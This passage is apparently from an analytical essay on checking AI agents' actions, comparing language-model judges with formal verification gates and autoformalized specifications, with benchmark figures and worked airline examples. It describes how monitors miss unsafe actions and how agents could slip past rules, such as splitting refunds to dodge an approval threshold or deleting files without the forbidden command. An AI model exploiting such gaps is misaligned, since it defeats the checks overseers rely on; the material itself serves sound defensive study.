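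Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Two judges that each miss 5% of unsafe actions would together miss one in 400 if their errors were independent, but one in 20 if they always erred together. When Bohnet and colleagues took a majority vote over five critiques by the same model, the share of correct plans rose from 79.7% to 84.6%. With an exact validator, the model reached about 93% on similar problems. Voting removes a model's occasional errors but not its consistent ones. The household study doesn't show how serious this problem is, because its judges reviewed mistakes made by people.

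VAL doesn't infer what a user meant, so it can't misinterpret a request the way a planner can. But an exact gate's rules can still contain the planner's misinterpretation if the same model wrote them.

### What would show that judges suffice

A convincing test would need many more unsafe actions than anyone has collected from real use. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 1% of unsafe actions, it must catch every one of about 300 ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). With Anthropic's 52 cases, even a perfect score would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 6%. The measured 17% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%.

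The unsafe actions should come from the agent that the judge will supervise, so that the results show any blind spots the two share. Some should also come from people trying to defeat the judge. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's judge with synthetic cases and withheld some of them. After Anthropic used the rest to strengthen the judge, its miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. A similar model should not decide which actions were unsafe. In the test that BestHub describes, Claude Opus labelled the actions, though people verified the labels.

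Rules that can be written for a solver are an easy source of such labels. An airline could run a judge and an exact gate on the same requests and count how often the judge approves a cancellation that the gate blocks. If the judge approved one in 1,000 of the blocked cancellations, the airline would have some reason to trust it on policies that nobody has formalised, though these are likely to be harder to judge.

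The acceptable miss rate depends on how much damage a miss can do. Restoring a backed-up branch takes a few minutes, but one wrong command on a live database can destroy a company's records. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when the judge is running.

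## Why tasks in ordinary language lack a specification

An exact gate never lets a forbidden action through by chance, as a judge may, but its proof covers only the statement it proved. ITWeb reported Garman's claim that the logic behind Greenlight leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", which is true of the formal rules at most. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, Greenlight can prove that an agent follows its rules but not that they are the right ones, and some of the meaning may get lost when the service turns English into formulas.

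For most tasks, nobody has written rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". Only seven had requirements precise enough to check against an agent's actions.

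### What a checker needs

A checker needs a fixed vocabulary, the list of objects and facts that formulas may mention. Every term needs a meaning that makes it definitely true or false in any given state. The checker also needs the effects of every action and a complete goal, meaning that the user would accept any plan that reaches it.

The table compares the earlier request for a trip from Lisbon to Rome and Vienna with a much shorter one.

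| A checker needs | The trip to Rome and Vienna | "Book me a reasonable trip" |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed vocabulary | Three flights, five days, two hotels, Vienna's art museums | Anything from a night bus to a cruise |
| A meaning for every term | "Within budget" means at most €1,000 in total | "Reasonable" has no test |
| The effects of every action | Each flight and each night adds a known price | The same, once the system knows what to look up |
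| A complete goal | Back on Friday, within budget, with a museum in Vienna | No destination, dates or budget |

The developer can supply the effects of actions once for all customers by writing a contract for each booking tool. The rest has to come from the traveller or from a guess. Even the longer request is incomplete, because its museum constraint allows any of Vienna's art museums, including one that is closed for renovation.

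### How requests fall short

Some requests are ambiguous, meaning they have several precise readings. "Back on Friday" could mean a flight that leaves on Friday or one that lands on Friday, and on an overnight route those are different flights. A solver can handle either reading, and asking the traveller one question settles which to use. Hong and colleagues found that in agent benchmarks, ambiguous requests are less common than requests that leave information out.

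People leave out what they take for granted. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 °C, use at most 200 watts, and meet limits on cost and volume. A cold plastic bag could meet this contract, and so could a machine that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles when somebody opens the door. The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will fail it if a customer runs a toaster inside. A human supplier fills such gaps with common sense, which a solver doesn't have. Adding clauses helps, but the buyer can't list every requirement and exception.

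Vague words such as "reasonable" have clear cases and borderline ones. Most people would call a nine-hour wait between flights unreasonable and a one-hour wait fine. If the designer sets the limit at four hours, the checker will reject a wait of four hours and one minute that saves the traveller €300. Even the people who write tests for agents don't apply vague words consistently. In a benchmark for sales software, Hong and colleagues found two nearly identical questions whose expected responses don't fit any single rule. The agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to answer "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?", but it should answer the version that begins "After assessing recent discussions".

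A designer can replace a vague rule with a precise one, but the two may not cover the same cases. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the passenger explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the passenger's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule, but it would deny compensation to a passenger who writes "you owe me for the hotel".

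Travellers sometimes discover a goal only when they see a plan. Someone who never thought about departure times may look at an itinerary with a 6 a.m. flight and realise that sleeping longer is worth €60. Asking questions beforehand would rarely uncover this, because a trip has too many features to ask about. The system has to show a plan and turn any objection into a new constraint. The simulated travellers in the experiment by Hao and colleagues had fixed wishes, so its results don't show how well a solver works for people who change their minds.

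A company's rules also have to satisfy several people. Cook told Werner Vogels that groups struggle to agree on rules and their meaning, and that contradictions in complex rules can go unnoticed until somebody tries to decide what the rules mean. Amazon's staff had this difficulty when they tried to define the exact meaning of AWS's access policies.

### Three bad plans with valid proofs

The corrected cancellation plan runs the flown check, and the checker accepts it. It can still do harm in at least three ways.

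A specification can lack a necessary rule. A passenger mistypes a reservation number, and the agent looks up a stranger's booking. The booking is five hours old and unflown, so the agent cancels it and refunds the stranger's card. The agent has satisfied Rule 1, because it checked the reservation it cancelled, and Rule 2, because the booking is recent. But nobody wrote a rule that the booking must belong to the person asking. Agent-C enforces a similar rule for an online shop's orders, and Hong and colleagues suggest one for airline tickets.

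That rule has gaps of its own. If a mother buys tickets for her family, her adult son can't cancel his own. Smith describes the same difficulty with a program that splits a number $C$ into factors. The specification is:

$$A \times B = C$$

Suppose a designer wants a program that factors an integer $C$, and specifies only that it must return two integers whose product is $C$. A program that always returns 1 and $C$ satisfies this specification, so for 14 it returns 1 and 14. If the designer then forbids the answer 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies the new version. Each correction closes one gap, but a proof that the program meets the specification can't show that no other gaps remain.

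**A rule is met emptily.** Suppose the airline adds a rule that a manager must approve every refund:

$$\forall r \in \text{Refund}\;\; \exists a \in \text{Approve}:\; a \prec r \,\wedge\, a.\text{id} = r.\text{id}$$

A plan that cancels the booking and then stops satisfies this formula because it contains no refunds, but the passenger loses both the flight and the money. Rules 1 and 2 are also true of any plan that never cancels anything, so a plan with no steps passes all three. The cancellation and modification rules that He and colleagues wrote for the airline have this form too.

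The designer can catch some of these cases by also asking the checker whether any run of the plan contains a refund. A rule that every cancellation must lead to a refund would reject the plan above. But an agent that refuses every request also satisfies that rule, because the rule applies only once the agent has cancelled something. To rule out needless refusals, the airline needs a rule triggered by the passenger's request, which the agent doesn't control. Whenever a passenger asks to cancel a qualifying booking, the run must end with that booking cancelled and refunded. Somebody then has to decide which of the passengers' ordinary-language messages count as asking.

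**The model of the world is wrong.** The hours tool's contract guarantees that it returns the time since booking. Suppose the reservation system records bookings in local time, and the agent's clock uses UTC. A passenger in Tokyo books at 9 a.m., which is midnight UTC, and asks to cancel 27 hours later, at 3 a.m. UTC. The tool subtracts 9 a.m. from 3 a.m. the next day and returns 18, so the agent cancels a booking that is too old. The proof is still valid, because it assumes that the tool does what its contract guarantees.

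SOTERIA's check of each result against the tool's contract probably wouldn't catch this error, because 18 is a plausible answer and the correct difference between the two recorded times.

Smith's main example of such an error occurred on 5 October 1960, when the American missile warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and no counter-attack followed. Smith argues that proving the station's software correct would probably not have prevented the alarm, because the designers' model left out the moon. A simulation built on the same model would have left it out too. An agent that has practised only on a simulated airline with one time zone has the same weakness.

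Monitors can catch some of these errors. Platzer (2019) described ModelPlex, a technique for deriving conditions that a monitor can check while a machine, such as a self-driving car, is running. The checks detect when the real system departs from the verified model, but only if the monitor can measure the departure.

### The older debate about program verification

Computer scientists have argued about what proofs can establish about programs since they began writing them. In 1969 Hoare wrote that, in principle, people could deduce every property of a program from its text. Ten years later Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, teach it and use it, and that nobody would do this with long, dull proofs about programs. James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof can cover an abstract algorithm, but that only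 observation can show how a running program behaves, because it is a physical process.

Smith objected to calling verified programs "correct" and preferred the term "relative consistency". A proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, and both are formal descriptions that people wrote using the same model. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but no theory of how the model relates to the world.

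The objection that nobody reads the proofs matters much less now that small trusted programs check them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that a proof means something only if people developed the program and the specification independently. That point matters more now, because in systems such as VeriGuard one language model writes both. Fetzer's claim is too strong if taken literally, since anyone can prove that a real lamp is either on or not on. But that proof gives no information about the lamp, and any useful proof about an airline's booking system depends on assumptions about the system that somebody has to test.

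Smith's objection has held up best. A blog post by egdaylight links it to a column by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proving that software meets its requirements would prevent few accidents. But her remark concerns software that engineers have already tested carefully, whereas language models still break written rules. Hong and colleagues found that agents given the rules only in their instructions broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks.

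Smith saw some value in the proofs, because trying to write one forces designers to state their model explicitly and exposes many simple bugs. But Smith thought a proof could supplement experience with the program in real use but never replace it.

### Specifying only what must never happen

Supporters of exact gates can accept all this and make the smaller claim that a designer who can't define a good trip may still be able to define some disastrous outcomes. Cook recommends specifying "the envelopes in which the agents can operate", restricting the agents to those limits, and proving properties of what they can do inside them.

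Let $W$ be the set of runs the user would be happy with and $H$ a set of harmful runs. A full specification would accept exactly the runs in $W$, and nobody can write that for "book me a reasonable trip". A partial specification accepts a larger set $A$ and has to meet only one condition:

$$A \cap H = \varnothing$$

The designer can define $H$ precisely without knowing $W$. If a second rule accepts the set $B$, the two rules together accept $A \cap B$, a subset of $A$. A new rule therefore can't readmit a run that an old rule excluded, so a company can start with one rule and add others as it learns.

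Many valuable rules are narrow enough to specify exactly. Amazon checks that its services encrypt stored data and never write credentials to logs. Help Net Security mentions an existing AWS check of whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. DonanımHaber gives the example of an agent that may spend at most $1,000 a month on its owner's credit card. Such rules use terms that already have exact meanings in the software, and they can stay the same for years while customers' requests keep changing. The traveller who wants a reasonable trip could set a spending limit and require confirmation before any non-refundable purchase, and a gate could enforce both.

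Smith concedes that models work better in what Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", where people have defined the relevant objects and relationships in advance, as in a warehouse inventory. An airline's reservation database is such a domain, but nobody has defined passengers' wishes in this way.

### How far partial specifications go

Hong and colleagues tested this reply by going through three policies and deciding which requirements ordinary program code could enforce.

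| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or requiring the user to confirm. Enforcing the rules in code also left task completion the same or better.

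The 74% figure probably overstates how much exact checks can enforce in general. Two of the policies come from the few benchmarks that already had checkable rules. For the third, a language model wrote most of the requirements after the researchers asked it for verifiable ones. Hong and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound because other techniques might enforce more. That may be true of these three policies, but it is little evidence about tasks for which nobody has written a policy.

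The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order in which it asks questions, and common sense. Violating some of these can do real damage. For example, the agent might wrongly tell a passenger that no visa is needed, and there would be no tool call to block.

An agent can also obey narrow rules without completing its task. One rule that He and colleagues wrote for Toolathlon requires every email recipient's address to contain an @ sign. This rule can block an email to a malformed address, but not one to the wrong client. Even when SOTERIA enforced all such rules, every model completed less than a fifth of the tasks.

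Some rules are less narrow than they look. Bice, speaking to Computertrends, compared an agent's rules to those of chess, in which the game itself determines how the pieces move, and gave the example that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. But the rules of chess mention only squares and pieces, while "stranded" is vague. It may or may not cover a passenger with a hotel room and a seat on tomorrow's flight. If it does, no plan can satisfy the rule on a night when snow closes the airport.

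Even a precise rule may leave another route to the same harm. Hong and colleagues mention a typical company rule that refunds above $50 need approval. An agent could get around it by issuing two refunds of $40. A monthly spending limit doesn't have this gap, because the monitor adds up all the payments. Another Toolathlon rule forbids `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, but an agent can delete the same files with other commands or a short script.

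A rule about the effect, such as "no file in this folder may disappear", would cover every way of removing a file, but to prove that a plan obeys it, the checker needs to know what every command does. An airline can write contracts for its 13 tools, but nobody has a complete model of everything a shell can run. In the review by Hong and colleagues, none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had a general set of verifiable rules, while five of the 25 for specialised agents did. For a coding agent, a more practical approach is to have the operating system refuse deletions in the folder, so that nobody has to predict which command would cause one.

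## Whether AI can write correct specifications

Somebody has to write even a partial specification. A language model writes at least the first draft in systems such as Greenlight, VeriGuard and PDDLCoder. SOTERIA's rules began as a model's drafts, which people then checked. If models could do this work alone, exact gates would become practical for many tasks that have no formal rules today, but the gates would also enforce any mistakes in the models' specifications that nobody noticed.

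### Valid, solvable and correct

Suppose a passenger asks an agent to move a booking to Saturday, and the model writes a planning problem whose goal is a flight on Sunday. The file follows the grammar of PDDL, so a parser accepts it. A planner finds a plan, and the validator VAL confirms that the plan reaches the goal in the file. All three tools work correctly, but the passenger gets a flight on the wrong day because the model wrote the wrong goal.

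To check whether a generated file describes the right problem, researchers need a reference file known to be correct and a way to decide whether two files describe the same problem. Comparing the text isn't enough. If a task has two blocks and block 1 must go on block 2, one file may list only that fact as the goal, while another adds that block 2 is on the table. The files are equivalent because block 2 can't be anywhere else. With a third block, they would differ, because block 2 could be on block 3.

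*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) automates this comparison for three standard domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. It expands each goal to include every fact that must be true in any reachable state that meets it. It then turns both files into graphs and checks whether some pairing of their objects makes the graphs identical. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the description. The best model fine-tuned on the task, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%.

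Those figures are now out of date, although Dantas and colleagues still cite them in calling specification the field's bottleneck. The figures also make the models' misunderstanding of the requests look worse than it was. Many errors came from assigning types to objects in domains that don't use types, a mistake that a simple comparison with the domain file can catch.

### What 2026 models achieve

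Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave newer models a domain file and a description and had them write the problem file. A parser, a check against the domain file, a planner and VAL tested each file, and a language model critic compared it with the description. If a file failed, the model that wrote it received feedback and tried again, with at most three attempts. The researchers compared the result with a reference file only after this process ended.

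Each run covered 60 problems, a few of which timed out. The table gives percentages without and then with one worked example in the prompt.

| Problems | GPT-5.5 passed the checks | GPT-5.5 matched the reference | Opus 4.7 passed the checks | Opus 4.7 matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium (same meaning) | 100 / 98 | 93 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Depots, logistics, satellites (same facts) | 100 / 100 | 67 / 98 | 93 / 100 | 61 / 67 |
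| Time and numbers (same facts) | 98 / 97 | 7 / 13 | 93 / 100 | 25 / 22 |

Claude Opus 4.7 matched all 60 Planetarium problems. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, but the improvement since 2024 is very large. The test is still not easy, since GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, reached only 27% without the example and 42% with it.

The lower two rows use a stricter comparison, which allows renamed and reordered objects but no other difference, so a file that expresses the right problem in an unexpected way counts as a mismatch. One worked example raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 67% to 98% on the second row, which suggests that most of its mismatches there were differences of convention. The example hardly helped on problems with time and numbers. Some of the mismatches on those problems were real errors, such as leaving out what the plan should minimise, but the share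 of faithful files could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%. The critic's verdicts aren't reliable enough to narrow that range. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts of a GPT-4.1-mini critic by hand, they agreed with 13, and 3 of the 12 files it had accepted were unfaithful.

These descriptions are also much closer to PDDL than ordinary speech is. Some came from templates that turned the reference file into English. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used looser wording. Employees of their company, which tests video games, wrote 90 goals, more than half of them without any experience with PDDL or having seen the domain files. Six models from 2025 translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

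The domain's vocabulary could not express half of those goals, and the right response was to say so. Each model still wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. These are the worrying errors for a gate, because the formula looks normal but means something the person didn't ask for. The models made many more of them before the researchers added to the prompt a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. The task was also narrow, since the model wrote only the goal. An expert had written the domain, and the starting state came from the game.

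### Right verdicts from wrong formal models

Where no reference exists, a researcher can check whether a formalisation at least leads to the right verdict. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, did this with PlanBench, whose problems describe a starting situation, the possible actions, a goal and a proposed plan in ordinary language. For each problem, a language model wrote a Kripke structure for the model checker NuSMV:

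1. It declared a true/false variable for every fact.
2. It set the variables to their starting values.
3. It wrote each action as a change that happens only if the action's preconditions hold.
4. It added a stage counter that takes the actions in the plan's order.

The language model also wrote the goal as the LTL formula $\mathsf{F}\,\text{goal}$, and NuSMV checked whether the plan reaches it. If NuSMV couldn't read the file, the plan received no verdict. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly, without a formal model.

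In the table, precision and recall concern accepting valid plans rather than flagging errors, and F1 combines the two. All figures are percentages.

| Method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formal model | 34.61 | 52.06 | 59.19 | 45.54 | 51.48 |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0 | 80.37 | 97.00 | 67.99 | 79.95 |
| GPT-5, formal model | 6.87 | 95.89 | 99.44 | 93.34 | 96.30 |
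| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0 | 99.59 | 99.65 | 99.65 | 99.65 |

GPT-5's F1 score of 96.3% is impressive next to GPT-4o's, but the scores exclude plans that received no verdict. If those count as failures, GPT-5's accuracy falls to about 89%. GPT-5 did better when it judged the plans directly, without a formal model, and took a third of the time. A company might still prefer formal verification if people could inspect and reuse the formal model, but in this experiment the language model wrote a new one for every plan.

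A correct verdict is also weak evidence that the formal model was correct. Suppose GPT-5 leaves out the precondition that a robot's hand must be empty before it picks up a block. A valid plan never breaks that precondition, so it still reaches the goal. An invalid plan that tries to move a covered block still fails. Only a plan that picks up a second block while the hand is full would expose the omission. GPT-5 could also work out the answer itself and write a formal model that agrees with it, as the formalisers that Amonkar and colleagues studied sometimes did. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent, and they leave the accuracy of the formal models to future work.

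### Amazon's policy translator

A company would want to translate its policy once and check many things against it. Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service in Amazon's Bedrock platform, works this way on text. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe its two stages. First, a language model splits a policy document into passages and turns each into typed variables and rules for an SMT solver, and the service merges variables that mean the same thing. Then, whenever a chatbot answers a question about the policy, language models translate the answer into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. With $M$ standing for the policy's rules, the answer is "valid" only if

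$$M \wedge P \wedge \neg C$$

is unsatisfiable.

Their example is a park with a $50 entry fee, a low-season reduction, a discount for seniors, credits that visitors can buy cheaply, and a tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and a chatbot answers no. The answer is wrong, because the solver finds that buying 15 credits lowers the total from $35.75 to about $35.34. Two Claude models that judged the answer directly called it valid.

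The main test used 563 answers to questions about policy documents, some correct and some that the researchers had made wrong. The service judged each answer three times, using policy translations that nobody had corrected by hand. It approved correct answers in 169 of 1,131 judgments, withholding approval in the other 85%, and approved wrong answers in 10 of 558. An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4%, which they define as one minus the share of all judgments that were wrong approvals. In logic, a sound checker makes no wrong approvals. The paper's definition is looser, and a service that approved nothing would score 100% on it.

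Of the answers the formal service approved, 94.4% were correct, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. AWS's *Prove It, Part 2* tells customers that over 99% of "valid" verdicts on this kind of data were correct, apparently confusing the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the answers directly with extended thinking, approved 55% of the correct ones, and 92.7% of its approvals were right. The formal service made far fewer wrong approvals mainly because it approved so few answers.

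An and colleagues argue that the low approval rate is acceptable because a company can send unapproved answers to a person or have the chatbot revise them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision using the solver's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

This service must translate the policy once and then every answer, and any of those translations can be wrong. A gate on an agent's tool calls is easier to get right. If it takes its values from the company's records, only the policy has to be translated, and people can review that translation before anyone relies on it.

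### Two translations of the 24-hour rule

One remedy is to translate the same text several times and have a solver compare the results. Take the airline's 24-hour rule for cancellations. Let $b$, $r$ and $c$ be the times, in hours, at which the passenger books, asks to cancel and has the booking cancelled. Two models might write:

- Translation A: $c - b \le 24$, which requires the cancellation itself to happen in time.
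- Translation B: $r - b \le 24$, which requires only the request to arrive in time.

The solver first looks for a case that A allows and B forbids:

$$b \le r \le c \;\wedge\; c - b \le 24 \;\wedge\; \neg(r - b \le 24)$$

There is none, because the request can't come after the cancellation. Then it looks for a case that B allows and A forbids:

$$b \le r \le c \;\wedge\; r - b \le 24 \;\wedge\; \neg(c - b \le 24)$$

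This is satisfiable, for example with $b = 0$, $r = 23$ and $c = 25$. The passenger asks after 23 hours, but a slow system delays the cancellation until hour 25. If both queries had been unsatisfiable, the translations would have been equivalent, but here A is stricter.

Amazon's service approves an answer only if three translations of it agree. This requirement reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169, so the share of approvals that were correct rose only from 92% to 94%.

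When translations disagree, choosing the most common one is risky. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes an AWS rule that all methods of a web interface (the kinds of request it accepts) must have logging turned on. A model translated the rule ten times. The largest group, with four translations, required logging on any methods that exist, so an interface with no methods would pass. Three translations matched the intended rule, which also required at least one method to exist.

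Their own system uses the solver to order the translations by strictness, then starts from the strictest and tries to loosen the rule one step at a time. At each step, the solver computes exactly which extra cases the looser version would allow, and a language model judges whether they all comply with the original sentence. If the model wrongly rejects a looser version, the airline gets a rule that is stricter than necessary but still safe to enforce. Tool contracts need the opposite bias, toward guaranteeing too little. A gate relies on them instead of enforcing them, so a contract that guarantees too much is unsafe.

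Acar and Goldweber tested this on 64 AWS rules. All translations agreed for 44 of them. An expert reviewed the other 20 and found that the most common translation was too weak in five cases. A model asked to pick the most consistent translation chose one that was too weak in two cases, and the ordered search never did. When the same model had to judge each translation as a whole, without the ordering, it chose one that was too weak in five cases and rejected all of them in six, so the smaller questions made a difference. But zero failures in 20 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and a partial audit of 152 further rules found three failures.

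Translations that agree may all misread a rule in the same way. Acar and Goldweber used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, both to write the translations and to judge them, and they report accuracy only for the 20 disputed rules.

### Asking the person who knows

The solver can find the cases where A and B differ, which are those with $r - b \le 24 < c - b$, but it can't determine which reading is correct. A manager can, without reading a formula, if the question is put in words: "If a passenger asks in time but the cancellation goes through late, should it count?" Amazon's service returns the two readings when its translations disagree, so that a chatbot can ask the customer which is right.

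An and colleagues had a model revise its ambiguous answers without human help. Only 25% of these answers became valid within five rounds, compared with 69% of answers whose truth had depended on a missing condition. They found that changing the policy's formalisation, for example by merging two variables with overlapping meanings, usually worked better.

Another remedy is to translate the formula back into ordinary language. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett automate this in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model formalises a sentence, translates the formula back, and formalises the new sentence. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system works out which step went wrong and tries to repair it. They tested the system on two parts of Texas law, one on transport and one on parks and wildlife.

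Translation A would pass this check whatever the airline meant. Translated back into English, it reads "the cancellation must happen no more than 24 hours after booking", which formalises to A again. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* points out that a successful round trip does not always show that the first translation was correct. It instead compares the original and the formula clause by clause in both directions.

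A person reading the returned sentence could notice the word "cancellation" and object, provided that the sentence describes the formula exactly. Amazon's service uses fixed "if … then …" templates here, because a language model might leave out the detail that matters. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports that language models explain access rules fluently but not precisely enough. The paper's tool computes which requests a rule allows, has a model simplify the description, and rejects the simplified version if it differs too much from the exact one. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing rule changes from 39% to 93%. However, access rules are easier to summarise than rules about sequences of actions.

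### Trying a rule on cases

People can often judge an example more easily than a formula. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin) applies this idea to farm robots. One language model writes the robot's mission, and another, working separately, writes an LTL formula for the same request. A program generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and a third model, from a different company, decides whether those runs match the request. SPIN checks the mission against the formula only after that decision.

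One request, to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", could mean two readings or four. The third model rejected the example runs, and the second model rewrote its formula. In five attempts at each of 14 missions, 11 missions succeeded every time, one succeeded four times and two succeeded twice.

When the mission and the formula disagree, the system cannot tell which is wrong, so it treats the formula as wrong first and the mission as wrong later. The two can also agree while both miss a requirement. In one example, a farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field about 285 feet long. The models had the field's dimensions, but nobody had asked for a rule that the robot must stay inside the field.

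Recorded actions can supply test cases. The airline could run translations A and B over last month's cancellations and list those on which they differ, which are the cases where a passenger asked in time but the cancellation went through late. Staff could then review what happened and choose a translation. An empty list would prove little, since the slow system that causes the delays may not have failed last month. Records are also more likely to expose rules that are too strict than rules that are too weak, because a strict rule blocks calls that staff recognise as legitimate, while a weak rule shows up only if somebody has already done what it should forbid.

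*Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a system in which a language model generates concrete examples and a solver checks the general formula against them. The examples may contain the same misreading as the formula. In Amazon's service, the solver generates cases from the translated policy and an expert supplies the expected verdicts, so a mismatch points to an error in the translation.

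### Contradictions, idle rules and expert review

A solver can find some faults in a specification without information about its intended meaning. Ryanair's refund policy gives no refund to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. Amazon's service had translated both passages as rules without exceptions, so under its formalisation no such passenger could exist. When someone asked about one, the solver reported that the premises were impossible and returned the two conflicting rules.

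AWS runs similar checks on Cedar rules for agents' tool calls, flagging rules that allow everything, forbid everything or have no effect. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites Cedar policies until two critics accept them, one of which can compare the policies with the original wording. AWS's checks would not flag translation A or B, because each is consistent and blocks some calls but not others.

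Expert review is the broadest check. An and colleagues measured its effect on the Ryanair policy by testing the service on 62 statements, 44 of them correct. With the automatic translation, the service approved 11 correct statements and 2 incorrect ones. After people spent several hours revising the rules, it approved 20 correct statements and no incorrect ones. The reviewers did not see about a third of the test statements during the revision.

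The document did not answer some of the questions that came up. The policy offers a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but does not make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim it. Ryanair would have to decide that, because a better translation could not settle it.

*interwhen* (2026) describes a system that generates checking programs from policies, and notes that inspecting these programs by hand takes expertise, especially when a policy has many rules. A model in this system writes a specification and then a Lean proof that the program matches it. With the proof, the reviewer doesn't have to inspect the program but still has to compare the specification with the policy.

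### What would settle the question

A convincing test would start with several hundred rules and requests in people's own words, including some that the available vocabulary can't express. Two experts would formalise each one independently and take their disagreements to the person who wrote it. A solver would then compare the model's formula with the agreed reference, using the same two queries as for translations A and B:

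| Allows a case that the reference forbids? | Forbids a case that the reference allows? | Verdict on the model's rule |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Same meaning |
| No | Yes | Too strict |
| Yes | No | Too weak |
| Yes | Yes | Too weak in some cases, too strict in others |

Unlike exact matching, this counts a different wording with the same meaning as correct. It also separates errors that let harmful actions through from those that only block good ones. As with judges, it would take about 300 cases without a harmful error to show that the rate of such errors is below 1%.

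The researchers should repeat the count after adding each remedy to learn how much solver comparison, reading back and expert review each contribute. They could also plant known errors in some of the formulas and record how many the reviewers find. They should score standing policies and one-off requests separately, because an airline can spend hours reviewing a cancellation policy it will use for years, while a traveller will spend a minute at most reviewing a request for a single trip. If reviewed policies passed and unreviewed requests failed, the airline could rely on its gate for company rules, but a system that formalises each traveller's wishes would still need the traveller to confirm them.

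## Combining exact checks with ranking scores

Even a correct specification usually leaves several acceptable plans, and something has to choose among them. The simplest way to combine a gate with a ranking score is to filter and then rank: discard every candidate that breaks a hard constraint, then take the best-scoring one that remains. If $C$ is the set of candidate plans, $\varphi$ the hard constraints and $s$ the ranking score, the choice is

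$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in C,\; x \models \varphi} s(x)$$

where $x \models \varphi$ means that plan $x$ satisfies the constraints. If no candidate does, nothing is chosen, and the system has to try again, refuse or ask a person. The score can come from a learned judge. Its mistakes may then give the customer a worse plan, but never one that breaks a written rule.

### Why a penalty is not a rule

Many systems instead use a single score and subtract points for each violation. Suppose an airline's agent has two plans for a cancellation. One follows every rule and scores 10. The other skips the check for whether the flight has already been flown, refunds the passenger sooner and scores 16. If the penalty is 5 points per violation, the second plan still wins with 11. A filter would reject it regardless of its score.

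A bigger penalty fixes this case. If scores lie between 0 and 20, a penalty of 21 makes every rule-breaking plan lose to every compliant one. The two methods then differ only when all the candidates break a rule, because the penalised score still picks the least bad plan while the filter rejects them all. If the score has no upper limit, as with expected revenue, no fixed penalty is safe in general. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, states that a penalty and a hard rule give the same answer if the penalty exceeds the constraint's multiplier, which is roughly how fast the best achievable score would rise if the rule were loosened. An airline would rarely know that number in advance.

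Sometimes no weight works at all. Suppose a traveller has €1,000 to spend and a choice of three trips:

| Trip | Price | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| A | €700 | 2 |
| B | €1,000 | 5 |
| C | €1,300 | 10 |

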